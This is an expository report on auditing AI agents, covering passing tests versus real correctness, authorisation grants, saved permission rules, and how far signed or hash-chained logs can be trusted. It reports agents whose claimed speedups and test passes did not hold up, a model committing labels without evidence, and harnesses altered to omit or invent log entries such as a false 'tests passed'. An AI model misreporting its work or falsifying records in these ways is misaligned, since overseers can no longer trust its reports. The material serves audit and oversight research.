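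A check must also specify what counts as done. *ComponentBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate graphical screens, includes a page with separate tables for invoices, orders and payouts. The agent has to filter the invoices table to late payments in euros and press that table's own Apply button. Choosing the right filters without pressing the button doesn't count, and neither does filtering the orders table. The test's designers also hid the target values from the agent, so it can't copy them from the page.

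Even a careful check covers only what its designer thought to describe. A check that the summary is in the client's inbox won't detect a second copy sent to a competitor. Like a comparison of snapshots, it misses any change the agent later reversed. It also won't detect that the agent got into the folder with a colleague's password, so an auditor needs to see the steps as well as the result. Nor can it show that the employee asked for the right thing.

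### Work that passes its tests and fails review

The fact that an agent submitted its work is weak evidence that the work is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs in which four models attempted 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all its runs, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44 per cent of them.

Automatic tests are better evidence, and software is a good field for measuring how much better, because experts can review the same code that passed the tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small comparison of test results with expert review. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the project developers' tests in 38 per cent of runs.

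METR then examined 15 of the submissions by hand and found none ready to merge into a project's main code. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but one of those four still had a fault in its core function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that the passing submissions would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix. But four is a tiny sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

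A larger study by METR (2026) addressed both problems. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 submissions by AI models to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human solutions, so METR expressed the models' acceptance rates as a share of that figure. After this adjustment, the rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests.

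Maintainers rejected some of the code because it broke other parts of the project or failed to solve the problem, and some because of its style or quality. Poor style makes the work incorrect only if the task required code that met the project's standards. The 24 points therefore probably overstate how often the tests passed code that didn't work. METR also points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human developers, and that newer models might do better.

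The gap between passing tests and being valid was larger for patches to compilers, the programs that translate source code into code a computer can run. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), an active maintainer of LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, reviewed every patch that had passed all the tests. The most successful combination of agent and model produced passing patches for 118 of 229 problems, and the maintainer judged 46 of them valid. For every combination, fewer than 42 per cent of the passing patches were valid. These figures rest on one person's judgement, although LLVM requires only one reviewer to approve a change.

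Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI notes in an analysis of coding benchmarks that developers often write tests to validate one specific change, so other working solutions may fail them. METR checked 27 problems for this and found one case.

An agent's claims about its code may be false even when a maintainer accepts the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 changes that coding agents proposed to make software more efficient. In one, the agent reported cutting a calculation from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged the change 1.1 hours after the agent submitted it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

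Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged changes. Eighteen met the researchers' criterion for delivering the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered a smaller improvement, and nine showed no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did with inputs that no test covered. The sample included only changes that also modified tests, so the proportions may differ for other changes.

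Some faults are found only later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged submissions by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human submissions to the same projects. The submissions that later needed a fix looked much like the others when they were merged, so a reviewer who saw only the record from that day would have had little chance of telling them apart.

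### How stored output comes to count as settled

An agent that emails a client the wrong delivery date misleads one person. If the agent also saves the date in the project notes, a second agent may copy it into a schedule. A third agent may then find the date in both places and take the match as confirmation. Nobody has checked the date, but each copy makes it look better supported. A colleague who opens the schedule a month later would have little reason to doubt it.

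*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes how stored information can gain authority as an observation becomes evidence, then an instruction, and then a rule that governs which tools an agent may use. The survey distinguishes permission to store an item from "activation authority", the item's right to influence a later decision. A firm could keep every note from every run for its auditors and let only a few guide later work. The distinction matters even for items that were right when the agent wrote them. An agent that correctly noted "Leave out the cost figures" for a client summary would be wrong to follow that note in a report to the firm's accountant.

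Rosen and Rosen propose marking items as active, superseded or historical to deal with those that have gone out of date. Where only one current version makes sense, as with the criteria for a decision, the system must return exactly one. If two versions are marked active, it must report a conflict rather than silently pick one. Rosen and Rosen suggest testing a system by introducing revisions and measuring how many outdated items it flags and how often it finds the right current version. They don't report results from such tests.

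"Active" means only that an item is the one to use. The latest version of the schedule can be active and still have the wrong date, so the firm also needs a mark for whether anyone has checked it. New items would start as unverified, and the agent that wrote an item could not change its mark. Jarmak proposes a similar rule for whole tasks, in which an agent's own report can move an attempt only as far as "outcome ready", and completing the work requires independently observed evidence.

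Marking work only as "verified" would have the same weakness as writing only "approved" beside R. Patel's name. The mark should show what the check covered, who or what carried it out, and when, and it should apply to only one version of the work. Jarmak ties each verdict to the version of the work, the version of the checking program and the environment in which that program ran, and treats a corrected version as a new item with no verdict.

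When somebody discovers that the date is wrong, marking the note as superseded doesn't correct the schedule. Rosen and Rosen's records list what each item depends on, so the firm could find everything that used the note if the agents had recorded those dependencies. Chen and colleagues found plenty of research on keeping bad items out of storage and blocking their use, but little evidence on repairing what agents had already derived from them.

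Marks also work only if the next agent acts on them. In the counting tests by Dip and colleagues, a warning barely reduced the number of wrong answers, while withholding the count almost eliminated them. Those tests used fresh tool results, and agents might treat marks on old notes differently. Still, a cautious firm would have the harness withhold unverified items from an agent that is about to do something hard to undo, such as emailing a client.

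## What shows that an action was authorised

An auditor checking whether the document agent had permission to send its summary will look in the record for an approval, such as "approved, R. Patel, 16:10". That entry is vague, and if the agent's own harness wrote it, it shows only that the harness registered an approval, not that Patel gave one.

### Confirmations and grants

Many harnesses pause before a risky tool call, such as sending an email, and ask the user to confirm it. When the user clicks a button, the harness logs the click as a confirmation and makes the call. Because the same program sends the email and records the approval, a single bug could make it send an unapproved email and log that someone approved it.

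A grant is a permission that a separate system issues and records. Many online services issue grants using OAuth, a standard under which a program called an authorization server gives one piece of software limited access to another. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), a July draft from staff at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, describes how agents could use OAuth. The employee signs in to the authorization server in a web browser and approves the access the agent has requested. The server sends the agent a code. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token, which identifies the agent, the employee and the permitted access. The mail service checks the token before it accepts a message. The token must never reach the model, because someone could trick the model into revealing it.

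An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf, without involving anyone. That token is genuine, but it shows only that the server's rules gave the agent access, so it can't satisfy a policy that requires a person's approval.

Kasselman and colleagues write that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". When the user clicks "yes", the agent should ask the authorization server for a grant, and the server might then send a notification to the user's phone. The server makes the final decision. They concede that the protocol their draft suggests for this is a poor fit for questions that come up in the middle of a run, when agents tend to ask them.

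Even a genuine grant may be too broad to show that someone approved a particular action. Access tokens usually work for many transactions, and permission to "send email for this employee" covers messages to the client, a competitor or a newspaper. To show that someone agreed to send this document to this client, the grant has to specify the call's arguments, at least the recipient and the attachment. The attachment's file name isn't enough, because the agent could revise the file after the approval and keep the name. A hash of the file would reveal the change. OAuth transaction tokens are similarly limited to the details they were made for, so a token for one payment can't be used for a larger one. But they are designed to pass requests safely between the parts of a service, and a firm would still have to connect them to a person's approval.

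The grant must also have been in force when the agent acted. A grant made at 17:00 doesn't authorise an email sent at 16:12, and neither does one that had expired or been withdrawn by 16:12.

### Turning a promise into a checkable claim

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies these requirements to a firm much like the one in the running example. The firm's agent is allowed to read one folder, summarise it and email documents, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check that statement, because it doesn't specify the policy, period or records. The firm has to settle the four elements of an auditable claim before anyone reaches a verdict. For emails sent in March 2026, the paper gives these elements as follows.

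| Element | The March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment to an outside address must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out. |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, written by the agent; the grant log, written by the authorization server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway that all external email must pass through |
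| Decision rule | The three verdicts below |

The paper adapts this approach from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. Before accepting a job, an accountant following the standard asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether they will be able to get the evidence.

Stating the claim precisely also narrows it. The March claim applies only to emails with attachments, and it allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient. A customer who had read only the original statement might have expected more. P-7 also accepts approval from any signed-in person, so an intern's approval counts as much as a partner's. A firm that wants to restrict who may release its documents would have to write that into the policy.

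The rule allows three verdicts:

- The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an action within its scope broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied.
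- Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

### The March emails in five states of evidence

The researchers constructed the records in this case for teaching and did not run an agent. They label the stages of evidence A to E.

In State A the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step, and it lets the agent email any address even though the task involves just one outside lawyer. The auditor might well want to raise that email permission with the firm, but a configuration doesn't show what the agent sent, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim about March is true.

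State B adds the three logs, and the auditor traces email tx-19 through them. At 10:02:11 the authorization server logged that a user, Alvarez, had approved a grant for this recipient and attachment. At 10:02:15 the gateway logged the delivery to the same recipient, with a matching hash that it had computed itself. The agent's log contains a reference to the same grant. This email complied with P-7, but the auditor would need the same evidence for every other email in March to support the claim.

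The email in State C, tx-23, went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account, but P-7 required a grant. The agent's log lists no grant, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains none that covers the email. The lack of a grant contradicts the March claim. Alvarez may still have meant to send the email, since the confirmation may well have been genuine.

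In State D, the agent's entry for tx-31 names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other records. The server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so an auditor would be wrong to report a violation. The email is undecidable, and the lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping. The log might also have held a grant for tx-23 if the lost hour came before that email was sent, because P-7 accepts a grant from any time before sending. The contradiction over tx-23 would then no longer stand, but the numbering of the emails suggests that the lost hour came later.

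State E may or may not be a second violation. The agent's log carries a valid signature and lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account, and the server has no grant for the fourth. A person may have sent the fourth email from the same account, and the claim covers only what the agent sent. That email stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, shows who sent the email.

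### Why one email can contradict the claim

The paper uses a simple model to prove some general results behind these verdicts. The model assumes that the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their records but never log an action that didn't happen. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record what passes through them, and that neither the agent nor its team can change those records. A "world" is one possible history of the period together with the records it left. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

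Lemma 1 shows that a sound rule must return "undecidable" when two worlds leave the same records but the claim is true in only one of them. The rule's verdict depends only on the records, so it is the same in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other. For example, an agent may have sent two emails, both with grants, or it may also have sent a third without a grant and left it out of its log. An auditor who has only that log can't tell which happened.

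Proposition 1 states when a single exception is enough to contradict a claim. Suppose the policy requires a grant for every action, the records show an action within the claim's scope, and the complete grant log contains no grant that covers it. The claim is then false in every world with these records, whatever else happened in March, so "contradicted" is the correct verdict. The action must have happened, because independent writers are accurate and the agent's side doesn't invent actions. No grant can have covered it, because the complete log would contain that grant.

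Corollary 2 covers policies that require a person to approve each action along with its arguments. If the independent records don't show this approval for even one action, no sound rule can return "supported". That verdict would be wrong if the claim is false. If the claim is true, there is a possible twin world in which nobody approved the action but all the records are the same. The independent records can match because they didn't show the approval in the first place, and the agent's records can match because the model allows the agent's side to log an approval that nobody gave. By Lemma 1, the sound verdict is then "undecidable".

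If the agent sent 400 emails in March, the auditor could contradict the claim that every email was authorised by finding one without a matching grant. Supporting the claim would take a matching grant for all 400, as well as independent evidence that there wasn't a 401st, which is the subject of the paper's Corollary 1. Any claim that begins with "every" is harder to support than to contradict. The difference matters more with agents, because the only record of many of their actions is the one they keep themselves.

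A firm that loses its grant log can't be shown to have sent emails without grants, so bad record-keeping protects it from the worst verdict. The paper proposes reporting the lost log separately, but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't show whether an action was authorised. A customer could settle this with a contract that treats "undecidable" as a failure.

The researchers haven't tested the method on a real agent. Their conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, since a firm could meet them all on paper and still have a way to send email that bypasses the gateway.

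### Separate words for separate checks

Tx-19 passed several checks. *The EMILIA Protocol* (Schrock, 2026), a draft from one company, requires a different word for each, where a report could easily call them all "verified". In the draft, the relying party is whoever must decide whether to act on the evidence, such as the operator of a mail gateway that checks grants before delivering anything.

| Term | Meaning | For an email |
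|---|---|---|
| VERIFIED | One piece of evidence passed its own checks. | The grant is genuine and comes from a server that the relying party trusts. |
| MATCH | Separately verified pieces of evidence refer to the same action. | The grant and the message have the same recipient and attachment hash. |
| SATISFIED | The evidence fills every slot that the relying party requires. | The policy calls for a person's approval, and the grant contains one. |
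| AUTHORIZED | The relying party's own policy permits the action. | The gateway's rules allow this email to go out now. |

Software that follows the draft must make a separate check before moving from one state to the next. A genuine grant for the wrong attachment would count as verified but not as matching, and a matching grant that the agent obtained for itself wouldn't satisfy a requirement for human approval. Authorisation doesn't show that the email arrived, and the draft has further terms for that.

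*The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026), a companion draft, narrows the last term to this exact action at this time. It forbids using a machine's decision to fill a slot meant for a named person. The software has to withhold authorisation if the grant has been revoked or has expired, or if its current status is unavailable. It should also save the status it found, because when an auditor checks a year later, the server may show only that the grant has since expired.

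*AID-1* (Watts, 2026), also a draft, similarly separates a valid signature from authority and from evidence that the action took place. These drafts are not standards, but the distinctions hold even if no one adopts the drafts. Schrock accepts that an organisation that doesn't need to prove anything to outsiders can manage with ordinary permissions and logs. That organisation's auditor could still write "the grant was genuine but did not match the attachment" instead of "verification failed".

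### A good answer without permission to act on it

Tests of agents can also confuse permission with something else, usually accuracy. In *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. Their agent merges data from two collections of brain scans, whose tables have short, poorly documented column names. One column contains diagnosis codes, and nothing records whether 0 or 1 means schizophrenia. A model could well guess correctly, but under the researchers' rules it must not write the guess into the merged data without evidence.

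The researchers gave two small models 230 cases. For each case, the model proposed a label and chose whether to accept the case, attempt a repair, abstain or refer it to a person. Each case also had a proposal from an earlier stage, which the model was supposed to check. They ran every case once with this proposal hidden and once with it visible, and compared the models' answers with reference answers.

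| | Gemma4, hidden | Gemma4, visible | Qwen3, hidden | Qwen3, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matched the reference | 85.7% | 87.0% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
| Action matched the reference | 40.9% | 83.0% | 26.5% | 37.4% |
| Tried to commit without sufficient evidence | 37.8% | 19.1% | 20.0% | 35.2% |

Gemma4 barely changed when judged by its labels, but it chose the right action twice as often. More worryingly, Qwen3's labels improved by more than 12 percentage points while its attempts to commit without sufficient evidence rose from a fifth of cases to over a third. A reviewer who looked only at the labels would have wrongly concluded that Qwen3 was making progress.

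The researchers also required the model to fill in a field indicating whether the earlier proposal matched its own label. Every response was valid JSON, a common data format, but Gemma4 left out the field in 10 per cent of cases and Qwen3 in 33 per cent. The controlling program sent those cases to a person instead of treating the missing field as a "no".

In a separate check, that program blocked Gemma4's reading of the diagnosis column in one collection, which left all 157 rows without a diagnosis. The blocked reading matched the diagnoses already in use for every row, so it was apparently right, but the model didn't have the evidence that the rules required. A firm that enforces permission strictly will sometimes block correct actions in this way.

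The researchers wrote the reference answers and expanded them with fixed rules, so a label that matches them is consistent with those rules but may not be true. Some of the correct actions may depend on the proposal, which would make the jump in Gemma4's second row partly automatic. Each model ran only once per condition. "Authorised" here means that the evidence met written rules, not that a person agreed. The result still applies to the document agent, because a high score for accurate summaries would not show whether it sends them only to people who are allowed to have them.

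### How an approval outgrows what the person agreed to

Suppose an employee lets the document agent email a client in September and clicks "always allow" to avoid being asked again. In November the agent emails another company, and the log entry is "allowed by saved rule". Whether the employee agreed to the November email depends on what rule the click saved.

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes the options for saved permission rules, based on building one harness and manually testing ten others. A rule may cover one exact command, all commands that start the same way, or everything a tool can do. The harness may store it in a file that only the user can change, in a project file that colleagues can also edit, or in memory until the session ends. If the model can write to the file, it can grant itself more permissions. Joshi therefore recommends storing the rule where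 the model can't change it and showing users what it covers before they save it. On a phone, where there isn't room to read what the rule covers, Joshi recommends that "always allow" permit one action only.

An old "always allow" rule can override a newer prohibition if the harness reads the old rule first. Joshi therefore requires harnesses to check prohibitions before anything else, and reports that Crewroom, the harness built for the work, didn't fully meet this requirement.

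*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed how eight production coding agents store approvals. Four of the agents turned an approval into a reusable rule. The rule could be as narrow as one exact command or as broad as a whole tool, and it could remain in force after the task or session in which the user gave the approval.

In these cases the user clicked and the harness followed its rules, so the log may look normal. The auditor therefore has to treat the click as approval of the rule and check separately whether the rule covered the later action. To do this, the auditor needs the rule's exact text, when it was saved, and what the employee saw at the time. A saved rule for the whole email tool would show that the harness was allowed to send the November email without asking, but it would be weak evidence that the employee agreed to that recipient.

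Permissions that pass from one agent to another are harder still to follow over time. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an organisation gives one agent permission to export data, and that agent passes it on to a second. The organisation then revokes the first agent's permission. The export must now stop unless the organisation had also given the second agent permission directly. Before the revocation, a list of current permissions would have looked the same either way.

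Choi and colleagues prove that the number of such hidden differences grows very quickly. The proof starts with a chain in which the organisation gives permission to agent 1, agent 1 to agent 2, and so on up to agent N. Everyone in the chain already has permission, so an extra grant that skips some of the links changes nobody's access today. It becomes decisive only if someone later revokes the other grants to the same agent. There are N(N − 1) ÷ 2 possible extra grants, and each may or may not exist, so at least

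2^(N(N − 1) ÷ 2)

different situations lie behind one and the same list. For ten agents that is about 35 trillion. Keeping track of them is cheap, since 45 yes-or-no entries would do, but the firm has to record who gave each permission to whom. A list of who has access now isn't enough.

The lack of a revocation notice proves little about whether a grant is still valid. Schrock points out that the notice may not have arrived, so anyone relying on the grant needs a current answer from a source that would know whether it has been revoked. If the notice arrives after an agent has sent an email, the revocation doesn't undo the email.

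### Approving each action or a whole batch

If a person approves every action separately, each approval covers one recipient and one attachment, and no saved rule can end up allowing more than intended. But an agent that sends 40 documents then needs 40 approvals, and the person may soon stop reading the requests. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* warns that this could encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestions without checking them, and favours having a person approve a limited batch through the authorization server. Joshi once saw harmless requests push users towards a mode that asks fewer questions. Neither source measured how often people stop reading, so the argument rests mainly on common sense.

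Some evidence on how many approvers a firm might need comes from another field. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, studied a system in which organisations exchange data, agents draft the policies that govern the exchange, and a person must approve each policy before it takes effect. Assuming that approvers are honest but have limited attention, they estimated that a central team would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations. Approving emails is a different job, but the estimate shows that human review can become a serious staffing cost.

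Their other finding bears on how to write a batch approval. They made 90 planned edits to a data-sharing agreement and tested each against 344,512 requests. Six of the edits changed only how a field was classified, not the policy's text. All six changed what the policy allowed, yet passed a filter that looked for changes in the text. Similarly, a manager might approve sending "all documents marked public" to a client, and a colleague might later mark the cost estimates as public. The approval would then release the cost estimates, even though its wording had not changed.

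A batch approval is therefore safest when it lists each document by its hash, names the recipient and gives an expiry date. P-7 permits almost exactly this, but without a time limit. An auditor can check such a grant as strictly as 40 separate ones, and the manager reads only one list. This works when somebody can draw up the list in advance. If the agent chooses the recipient during the run, or the action would be hard to undo, asking again is worth the interruption. A batch described only by a label or a purpose is closer to "always allow" and is poor evidence that anyone agreed to a particular email.

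### What the approver understood

However the firm asks for approval, the record shows at most that someone using an account accepted a request. The proofs above depend on that person being the account's holder, but a colleague may have used the holder's unlocked computer. Kasselman and colleagues recommend phishing-resistant sign-in methods, such as passkeys, which make impersonation harder.

Even if Alvarez approved the grant for tx-19, the grant doesn't show whether Alvarez opened the attachment or understood what was in it. Schrock lists several ways human approval can go wrong even when the evidence looks sound, including tiredness, pressure from someone else, and a screen that displays the action incorrectly. Requiring approval from two people, neither of whom started the task, reduces some of these risks but doesn't help much if both are tired.

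The design of the request also affects how well an approval shows that the user authorised the action. Models often write the description that the user sees, and they can describe a dangerous command in reassuring terms. Joshi wants the harness to show its own warning first and to make hidden characters visible. Each request also needs its own identifier, since otherwise a click may count as the answer to a request the user never saw. Records of refusals can mislead too, because a harness that shuts down with a request still open may record the answer as "cancel", which looks like a decision by the user.

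A firm can at least save the request exactly as the approver saw it, along with any attachment and the time between display and click. If the approver accepted a twelve-page summary in two seconds, the auditor has good reason to doubt that they read it. A delay of ten minutes doesn't show that they did, since they may have spent the time on something else.

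## Who writes the record, and what tamper protection proves

A saved approval request helps an auditor only if the program that saved it recorded what the approver saw and nobody has altered it since. Cryptography can reveal later alterations, but an auditor needs a record from a different writer to find out whether the program recorded something false or nothing at all.

### Four levels of protection

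Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record from 0 to 3.

| Level | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 0, none | Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. |
| 1, append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link binds them together. |
| 2, hash-chained | Changing one entry makes the later links fail. |
| 3, signed | A third party can verify entries without relying on the system that produced them. |

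Level 1 depends on who runs the storage. A database can reject every request to change or delete a row, but its owner can turn that rule off.

The signer keeps a private key, which produces the signature, and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this entry. If the harness holds the private key, it can sign a false entry as easily as a true one.

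Also, tamper protection can reveal only changes made after someone applies it. If the document agent's log sits in an ordinary file until the firm signs it on Friday, the signature can't reveal earlier changes. Nian and colleagues therefore warn that a late signature can't establish that the log was intact at signing.

### A hash chain with three entries

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

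h_i = H(h_{i−1} || e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. Suppose the document agent's log has three entries. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to three characters.

| i | Entry e_i | Hash h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16:05, opened the cost file | a41 |
| 2 | 16:12, emailed the summary to the client | 7c9 |
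| 3 | 16:13, deleted the draft | e05 |

An administrator later changes the recipient in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates the entry's hash gets d13 instead of 7c9, which reveals the change. The administrator could replace 7c9 with d13, but h_3 depends on h_2, so the check would then fail at entry 3. To hide the edit, the administrator has to recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards. A computer can do this quickly even for a long log, and the rebuilt chain passes the check.

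The rebuilt chain ends in a different hash, say 5b8. The auditor can notice this only if another party holds a checkpoint, which is a note from before the edit that reads "three entries, final hash e05". If the log has since grown, the auditor can use the count to find where e05 should appear. The checkpoint also lets the auditor detect that an administrator cut off entry 3, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the shortened chain still verifies. Signatures make rebuilding harder because only someone with the private key can sign the new hashes, but they don't stop an administrator who has the key.

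Now suppose the agent also emailed a competitor at 16:12 and the harness never wrote an entry for it. The three hashes are still correct and the checkpoint still matches. Nothing in the chain depends on the unrecorded email, so no check of the chain can find it.

A checkpoint covers only the entries that existed when somebody took it. If the firm sends one to an outside party every midnight, the administrator has until midnight to rebuild that day's entries.

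### Why a sealed log can't show that it is complete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* turns the missing email into a general result, under the same assumptions as its result about approvals.

Corollary 1 concerns a claim that every action met a policy. Suppose that in any possible history the agent could have taken one more action that broke the policy, without changing the independent records. Then no sound rule can ever return "supported". As with a missing approval, the records aren't enough to settle the claim, because the agent's side could leave the extra violation out of its log. The violation would then make a true claim false without changing any record.

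Corollary 3 covers the same situation with tamper protection added. Signatures, hash chains and even independent checkpoints of the agent's own entries can't justify a finding of "supported". The omitted action changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoint, so every check passes whether or not the violation happened.

Firms advertise logs as "complete and tamper-proof", but the corollaries show that these two claims need different evidence. An auditor can test for tampering by checking the signatures and the chain against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds. To test completeness, the auditor needs a record that the agent's side doesn't write. Financial auditors already work this way when they start from a bank's or customer's confirmation and look for the matching entry in the books.

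A firm can avoid Corollary 1 by making its premise false. If every external email has to pass through a gateway that another team runs, an extra email would change the gateway's log, and the agent's side couldn't hide it.

A faulty or dishonest harness could also invent actions, a possibility that the paper's model rules out.

### What harnesses record about themselves

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of 16 open-source agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. They found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the harness itself wrote it, and one of these added a checksum that the harness also computed. The other 13 kept nothing of the kind.

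A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line number for each. A model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no independent record. Two people rechecked 33 of the first model's judgements about other features of the frameworks and agreed with 26, just below the 80 per cent minimum the researchers had set in advance, so the paper makes no claims about those features. They didn't recheck the verdicts on independent records. The audit also left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and couldn't show what companies add around a framework when they deploy it.

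Dai and colleagues rank records on a scale based on the number of writers. The lowest rank is a record that the harness may rewrite or delete. The second is an append-only record by a single writer, with or without a hash chain. The third is a record compared with a second writer's account, the fourth adds an outside checkpoint, and the highest is a ledger that several parties keep. A log that the harness alone chains and signs would reach Level 3 on the scale by Nian and colleagues, but only the second-lowest rank on Dai and colleagues' scale. A buyer who hears that a product has "Level 3 integrity" should therefore ask who wrote the entries.

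To illustrate what a harness's own seal proves, the researchers modified aider, a coding agent, to write false records during 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In the other 14 it added a statement that all the tests had passed, which the model never made. The hash chain in aider's records still verified in all 28 cases, as it had to, because the program hashed whatever it wrote.

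A harness can also leave things out of the record when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but the saved record includes neither the reply nor the refusal. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, from 19 of the runs, were missing from the saved records. Of these, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and the researchers could not explain the other two.

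SWE-agent refused these calls, so the records omitted attempted actions, not changes to files. Missing attempts still matter for an audit. If a document agent tries to email a competitor and the harness rejects the call because of a badly formed argument, the auditor would want to know that the agent tried.

Such gaps were unusual overall. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside ledger and judged that 33 would mislead a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of the 33. Nothing in the misleading records distinguished them from the rest, so the researchers found the problem only because they had the ledger.

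### Whether a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced reader could spot a false record from small inconsistencies. They used records from five coding agents, which each attempted 14 programming tasks twice. Three language models read the 140 records and named the fault that each agent had been trying to fix.

They also read 115 of the records in both their original form and a version with one change, each in a separate session. The change removed an entry, rewrote one, or added one describing something that hadn't happened. Twenty people judged the same copies, with three people judging each copy. Five other people named the faults in one record per task.

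| Reader | Named the fault | Called altered copies altered | Called originals altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85 per cent of the altered records, but also two in five of the genuine ones. Sonnet was much better at telling the two apart, but still missed half of the alterations. Sonnet and DeepSeek were both good at naming faults, so understanding a record evidently doesn't make a reader good at noticing that it is wrong.

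The researchers had repaired the script that made these alterations until Sonnet, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5 per cent of the time. Cruder edits would presumably be easier to spot.

Missing entries were especially hard to detect, because a clean omission gives the reader no false statement to doubt. The researchers asked Sonnet and DeepSeek directly whether aider's records were faithful accounts of the run. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Both models did far better with the invented statement about passing tests, which Sonnet flagged every time and DeepSeek flagged 11 times out of 14.

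The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated. They had to quote the passages they relied on, and a mechanical rule labelled each passage by who wrote it. The rule counted anything other than the agent's own words as corroborated, even tool output that the harness had filed. By this lenient standard, 69 per cent of Sonnet's citations were corroborated, while Sonnet put the figure at 87 per cent. For DeepSeek, the rule's figure was 48 per cent and the model's was 94. For Gemini, they were 41 and 96. Five people checked the rule's labels for 100 citations and agreed with 82, so errors in the rule probably don't explain gaps as large as DeepSeek's and Gemini's.

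An auditor who uses a model to read logs should use a separate program to label each quoted passage with its author. It isn't enough to ask the model how well the evidence supports its conclusion.

### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues next kept their own ledger at two points that a coding agent's harness can't avoid. A proxy relayed traffic between the harness and the model and logged every request and reply. A monitor logged every process that started and every file that changed.

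Another program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. It classified a message found only in the ledger as an omission, and text found only in the record as a fabrication or a rewrite. The program needed a short rule for each record format and a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error notice.

| Test | Alterations found | Originals wrongly flagged |
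|---|---|---|
| Aider's 28 false records | 28 of 28 | None of 28 honest aider records |
| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The result for the three harnesses with GPT-5.5 is the most convincing because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before those runs. In the DeepSeek test, they added some exemptions after reading the records, and without those the program would have flagged 37 originals instead of one. The rules that produced the zero result were strict enough to detect mismatches, since every record failed when the program compared it with a different task's ledger.

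The zeros apply only to the search for invented or rewritten text. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 originals, and SWE-agent had dropped a call in each of them.

One of the two missed alterations changed "failed" to "passed" in a test result, so someone reading the record would think the test had passed. Logging model traffic couldn't catch this change because the result was the last tool output of the run, and the harness never sent it back to the model. The proxy therefore had no copy to compare.

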